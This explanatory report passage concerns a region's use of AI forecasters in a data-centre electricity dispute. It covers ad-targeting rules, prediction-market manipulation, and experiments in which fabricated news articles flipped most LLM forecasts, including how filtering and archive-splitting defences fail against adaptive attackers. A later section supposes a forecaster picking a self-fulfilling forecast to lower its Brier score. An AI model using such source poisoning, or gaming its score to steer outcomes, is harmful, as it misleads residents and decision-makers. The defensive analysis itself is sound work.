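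European courts allow more restriction. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. An animal-welfare organisation brought the challenge, so the ban restricts civic groups as well as political parties. Parties get free broadcasting time, which partly makes up for the loss of paid ads, but an animal-welfare group doesn't get any.

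### Data, uses, tools or channels

A legislature could restrict targeting at four points. In the region's dispute, the restrictions would probably work like this:

| What the law restricts | What the developer could no longer do | How it might get round the rule | Cost to civic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Buy profiles of households that never agreed to it | Use postcodes and other proxies, or its own customer data | New groups have no list of their own |
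| Uses | Choose each household's letter by its predicted reaction | Do it privately and give another reason | Charities lose it too, unless the law exempts them |
| Tools | Ask a commercial model to pick households | Use an open model or a statistics program | They lose cheap help that the developer can replace |
| Delivery channels | Show different online ads to different residents | Use letters, phone calls or home visits | They may lose paid reach altogether |

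Limits on data are worth having for privacy, but they may not reduce persuasion much. Tappin and colleagues got the full benefit of targeting from a single characteristic, so a rule that allowed age but forbade detailed profiles could preserve most of the gain. Limits on tools look weakest because the developer has many substitutes. A limit on uses addresses the problem directly, but the regulator would depend on staff reporting their employer or on a duty to disclose such models in lobbying reports.

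Delivery channels are the easiest to watch, because someone other than the advertiser handles the message. The European experience doesn't count against all such rules, since the platforms stopped selling political ads altogether, which the law didn't require. A narrower rule could let the developer and the tenants' group buy ads that any adult in the region might see, but forbid the platform to use residents' predicted responses to choose who sees them. The platform would check each buyer's identity, as Google does, and publish every version of every ad on the day it first ran. A resident could then read what the developer tells her neighbours, including messages she wasn't shown because of a model's prediction.

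This rule has a gap, because ad platforms normally choose for themselves which users see an ad, based on who is likely to click. The law would have to ban this for political ads, and the platforms might leave again. The region could prepare by giving both sides space in a leaflet sent to every household. At 50 cents each, leaflets for 100,000 households would cost $50,000.

The region has the most control over its own forecaster. Its contracts can forbid questions about how named residents, households or small neighbourhoods will react, and the provider can refuse them automatically. The developer can still ask another model those questions, but the public won't have paid for the answers.

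## How could a public AI forecast be manipulated, and what protects it?

A developer that can't query the region's AI forecaster about its residents can still try to influence the forecasts they receive. It can do this without bribery or hacking, because AI forecasters rely on news articles and market prices that other people supply. Errors can also arise without manipulation. Forecasters built on the same few models tend to make the same mistakes, and publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. There are partial safeguards against all of these problems. Those that researchers have tested against false sources work best when whoever runs the forecaster also controls the archive it searches.

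### Misleading sources

Most influence on sources will be legal. The developer can commission studies and issue press releases, which an AI forecaster will find when it searches for news about data centres and bills. A tenants' group can do the same, but with less money. Fabricated news is more extreme, but it is the case researchers have tested directly, in two experiments from autumn 2026.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added misleading articles to a private collection of 17.4 million news articles, then ran three forecasters built on small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions with known answers. Of the forecasts that could have been pushed across the 50% line, a single misleading article pushed 56% across, and five pushed about 70%. One forecaster's probability that Tether, which issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%.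 Some forecasts would have crossed the line anyway, since five balanced articles on the same subject pushed 17–32% of them across. The forecasters were also weak. All three would have scored better by answering 15% to every question, because 15% of the questions turned out "yes".

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five much stronger models on 491 questions about share prices, politics, sport and the economy. Models that read a false article contradicting their original forecast switched to the article's side 82% of the time on share prices and 74% of the time on the other questions. A genuine article in the same position changed only about a third as many decisions, so new material alone doesn't explain the switching.

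Zhang and Stadie also used published descriptions to rebuild two of the best systems on ForecastBench, from the investment firm Bridgewater and from xAI. These systems search more widely than a simple forecaster. They found the false article in about nine runs out of ten, compared with one in six for the simple forecaster. On political questions, they reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had opposed the article. Searching widely makes such systems accurate, but it also exposes them to false reports. However, the rebuilt systems searched only a few thousand passages, and a single article competes with far more on the open web.

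The models couldn't easily have checked the story. When shown one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones as fake, but also 46% of the genuine ones. In 29% of runs, the supervising model in Bridgewater's design noted in its written reasoning that the story came from a single report or appeared nowhere else. The supervisor can replace the average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

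Average accuracy may not reveal the harm. On share prices, the models picked the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. But when the false article pointed the wrong way, their accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The attack didn't lower their average accuracy because their original forecasts were no better than a coin toss. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the original forecasts contained more information, and articles aimed against them raised one forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.18 to 0.37. A public forecaster's scores should therefore get noticeably worse if a campaign targets hundreds of its questions, but probably not if it targets only the forecast about the cap.

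For the region, ordinary press releases may matter more than fake stories. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites, and the forecasts moved by the same amount under either label. If better models behave similarly, the developer's announcement may influence a forecast as much as an independent report does. The long horizon may help a little, since Zhang and Stadie found that false articles reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts but 54% of thirty-day ones. Nobody has tested forecasts several years ahead.

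### Manipulated market prices

Many AI forecasters do little more than repeat the market price, so a manipulator who can move a price and keep it there could also move their forecasts.

An experiment by the economists Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, published in 2006, suggested that manipulating a market's forecast is difficult. Groups of 12 people traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100 units. Each trader was told one value that was wrong, so the group could find the true value only by combining their clues through the price. In some sessions, half the traders earned more if the price was high. These traders offered to pay more, but the others adjusted the prices they would accept, and the market was as accurate as in sessions without manipulators.

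Later laboratory work makes this less reassuring. The design builds on a 1988 study, which *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to replicate, although markets with modified rules did combine the traders' information. If prices in the original design were never very accurate, manipulators had little accuracy to reduce. Porter also co-wrote *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which found that well-funded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the price.

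Evidence from real markets is also divided. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined three American election markets and found that prices soon recovered from manipulation attempts. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) ran a much larger experiment on the platform Manifold and found effects that lasted for months.

| Market | Change in price | How long it lasted |
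|---|---|---|
| New York presidential betting, 1880–1944 | About 3.5 points on the day of an alleged manipulation | Gone within two days, though prices then crept up again |
| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | About 4% after the researchers' own trades | Half gone in two hours, all within twelve |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | George W. Bush's price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes | Minutes |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points up or down, chosen at random | More than half the effect remained after 60 days |

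The New York evidence relies on accusations in newspapers, some of which were probably false. Rhode and Strumpf knew exactly what had happened in Iowa because one of them made the trades, but they planned only 11, worth $3,116 in all. A presidential election also attracts far more traders than a question about a region's electricity bills would. In New York, the effects of manipulation seemed to last longer in state and city races.

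Manifold is closer to what the region could expect. The experiment covered 817 markets with an average of 27 traders each. The researchers pushed some prices up and others down, opening a 10-point gap between the two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Markets with more traders recovered better, as did those whose question also appeared on Metaculus. At the time, Manifold's currency could be converted only into charitable donations, but a follow-up with a currency worth real dollars gave broadly similar results.

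The result about Metaculus suggests that a public AI forecast could protect a market by giving traders an outside estimate, but only if the AI didn't get that estimate from the market. Otherwise the manipulated price and the forecast would appear to confirm each other.

A manipulator can also succeed by getting publicity, even if the price later recovers. The trader behind the TradeSports crash put in about $20,000 and got coverage in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which suspicion also did damage. Decision-makers who suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices, even when there was none.

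### Do manipulators pay for accuracy?

According to one argument, manipulators make prices more accurate. Suppose a share pays $1 if household bills rise steeply by 2030, and the evidence supports a 55% chance. The developer sells shares until the price falls to 40 cents. A trader who has studied the evidence can then buy shares worth 55 cents for 40. She would expect to make $1,500 on 10,000 shares, so it is worth spending $1,000 on research that she wouldn't otherwise have done. Her buying pushes the price back up, and her expected profit comes from the developer.

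*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a market in which traders don't know exactly what price a manipulator wants. The average price that manipulators aim for doesn't affect accuracy, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can improve accuracy, because it raises the reward for being well informed.

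This works only if traders suspect manipulation and are right, on average, about its direction. Some of them must be able to discover the truth, have enough money to act on it, and be willing to wait until 2030 to be paid. They also have to correct the price before the council votes. Presidential markets meet most of these conditions, but a market with 27 traders may meet none. Cheap AI research should help, unless all the traders' AI forecasters read the same misleading report.

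The argument is weakest for conditional markets, which residents would find most useful. The developer can bid up the probability of a steep rise under the cap. If this frightens the council into rejecting the cap, the market refunds every bet, so the developer loses no money and the people who bet against it earn none.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

The best-known recent cases on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi involve inside information or control over the outcome more than attempts to push a price. In early January 2026, a Polymarket account made more than $400,000 from bets of about $32,000 that Nicolás Maduro would soon lose power in Venezuela. The account was opened days before American forces captured him. In February, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations. The same month, Kalshi announced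 penalties for a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race, and for an editor who had worked for the YouTuber MrBeast and traded on what he knew about forthcoming videos.

Insider trading usually makes a market price more accurate, which helps an AI forecaster that uses the price. But residents who see the price jump can't tell whether an insider or a manipulator moved it. An insider may also be able to change the outcome. For example, a councillor who has bet that the vote on the cap will slip to next year has a reason to delay it by asking for another report.

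Other people have interfered with how a market decides what happened. In March 2025 a $7 million Polymarket question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States paid out as "yes" although the two countries hadn't agreed on one. Polymarket lets holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, and one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. That November, an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance shortly before a market that relied on the map paid out. Such cases can also corrupt the records that developers use to train and score AI forecasters. The region should therefore say in advance who will settle each question and what happens if the official source is later corrected.

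### When several models make the same mistake

Consulting several AI forecasters protects residents less if they all make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. These were general test questions, so the findings apply to forecasting only by analogy. Zhang and Stadie's experiments with false articles show more directly that the same source can mislead different models. On the prediction-market questions, they used models from four companies, and all four followed the false article between 73% and 77% of the time.

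*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether models can correct each other. Groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups contained one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while others contained three copies of one model. The study also varied whether the three models received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

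They measured the accuracy of each group's median forecast by log loss. For one question this is −ln(q), where q is the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Log loss before review | After review | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
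| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Reviewing helped only when the models were different, and the gain was about 4%. The researchers didn't adjust for having run four tests. The simplest adjustment requires a p-value below 0.0125, which even the best result misses. Still, the pattern makes sense, and the researchers speculate that copies share the same biases and so add no new perspective. The experiment can't show whether different models also help by pooling facts, because the background information didn't improve any model's forecasts.

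The groups of different models were already more accurate before the review, though the researchers didn't test that difference. The region could let its providers' models review each other, but it should publish the first-round forecasts too. After a review, three similar answers may mean that two models moved their forecasts toward the third's, perhaps because of a false report that only the third had found.

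### Forecasts that change the event

Even a flawless forecaster with honest sources would face another problem, because people respond to what it publishes. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this "performative prediction". In general, the forecast affects the distribution of outcomes. For a single event, let p be the published probability and f(p) the true chance of the event once people have seen p. The forecast is accurate only if

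p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

A self-defeating forecast pushes the outcome away from itself. Suppose the region will have an 80% chance of a power cut on a hot evening if nobody expects one, and that people use less electricity when they hear a worrying forecast, so that

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the forecaster ignores this and publishes 80%, the chance of a power cut falls to 32%, and the forecast looks badly wrong. A forecast of 50% would match the resulting chance (the fixed point). But the wrong forecast is better for residents, who face a 32% chance of a power cut instead of 50%. A forecasting office might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, and this would work until people noticed.

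A self-fulfilling forecast may have several fixed points, meaning values that would be accurate if published. Suppose lenders will finance a data centre only if the published chance that it opens by 2030 is at least 50%. With their money the chance is 70%, and without it the chance is 10%. Forecasts of 70% and 10% would both be accurate, so the forecaster can decide whether the data centre is financed by choosing which to publish, and nobody could fault the accuracy of either.

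The Brier score doesn't settle which to publish, and it may favour the wrong one. The expected score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

At a fixed point, the first part of the score is zero, and the second part is 0.21 for the forecast of 70% and 0.09 for the forecast of 10%. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster that only minimised its score would publish 10% and stop the project. There seems to be no evidence that today's systems do this. Training on past events doesn't teach it, because a forecast can't change what has already happened, but training on live questions might.

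If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose the utility hires emergency generators whenever the forecast chance of a power cut reaches 50%, which lowers the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

Forecasts can change behaviour. In an election game run by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), people were less likely to vote when they saw a lopsided probability of victory. In October 2025, people had bet about $84,000 on whether Coinbase would say certain words during a call with investors. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading those words out.

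When a forecast could affect the event, the region should publish the conditions the forecast depends on. "10% if lenders stay away, 70% if they lend" is more useful to residents and lenders than either number alone. The staff could also ask the forecaster what would happen if they published 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which would cost $88 at $8 per question. The answers would be uncertain because they are causal forecasts of how people would react, but they would at least show whether publication was likely to matter.

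### What the safeguards cost

The region's programme of 3,600 forecasts, with careful wording and some checking, came to $86,400. It already included three providers. The other costs here are guesses.

| Safeguard | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent models | $19,200 of the existing budget, compared with using one provider | Mistakes the models share, and false sources they all read |
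| Questions fixed in advance | $36,000 of the existing budget, for the wording | Badly chosen questions; it also gives manipulators notice |
| Archived sources | $10,000 to check 2,000 documents for five minutes each | Genuine documents that are one-sided, and late news |
| Paid challengers | $20,000 for two critics | Errors that neither critic notices |
| Published scores | $2,400 for 100 short-range questions to three providers | Interference with one important forecast, and skill over several years |

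The three new items would bring the total to $118,800, or about $1.19 per household.

An archive has the strongest direct evidence because it makes other defences possible. Zhang and Stadie tested two of them. In the first, a model read every passage and removed any it judged fabricated, which cut the share of reversed forecasts from 74% to 23%. The second split the archive into eight parts, ran a separate forecast on each and took the median, so that one false document could affect only one run. This cut the share from 82% to 14%. Some forecasts change between runs even without a false article, so both defences stopped most of the effect of a single article.

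The filter also removed a third of the genuine passages and almost half of the genuine breaking news. Neither defence worked alone once the attacker adapted to it. Together they stopped four false articles but not sixteen, and each forecast required 48 calls to a model instead of one. Even without false articles, the combination changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the undefended system.

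Splitting the archive also requires control of it, which a commercial forecaster that searches the open web doesn't have. A region can have that control, because most of what matters for its electricity bills is in utility filings, planning applications, official statistics and a few newspapers. The staff could keep dated copies of these and confirm where each one came from. In Lu and Zhang's tests, using only the 2,000 most common publishers stopped false articles from unknown outlets without making ordinary forecasts worse, but it gave no protection when the publisher's name was false, so the staff would need to check each article's origin even with a list of trusted publishers.

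The evidence for fixing questions in advance comes from medicine, so it applies only by analogy. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments reported a benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 after researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed too, but the fall suggests that choosing the outcome later had made many treatments look better than they were. For an AI forecaster, publishing the question early has a drawback, because it gives attackers all the information they were assumed to have in the false-article experiments. The region could freeze a first version of its archive before it announces the wording, and have a person check anything added later. Zhang and Stadie mention giving more weight to sources that have been in an archive for longer, but nobody has tested this weighting.

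Nobody appears to have tested paid challengers on a public AI forecast either. The supervising model recorded doubts but had no power to act on them, which suggests that a challenger should be able to delay publication for a few days. A challenger should also have a private copy of the forecaster to test. If the developer and the tenants' group each nominate a challenger, as in the assembly, the region should pay both so that the side with less money still gets a competent critic.

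Challengers could also rerun an important forecast several times, leaving out a different main source each time. With ten sources, this would cost $80, plus the cost of a few repeats to measure the ordinary variation between runs. If the forecast chance of a steep rise in bills fell from 55% to 40% without one consultant's report, residents would know to read that report before the vote.
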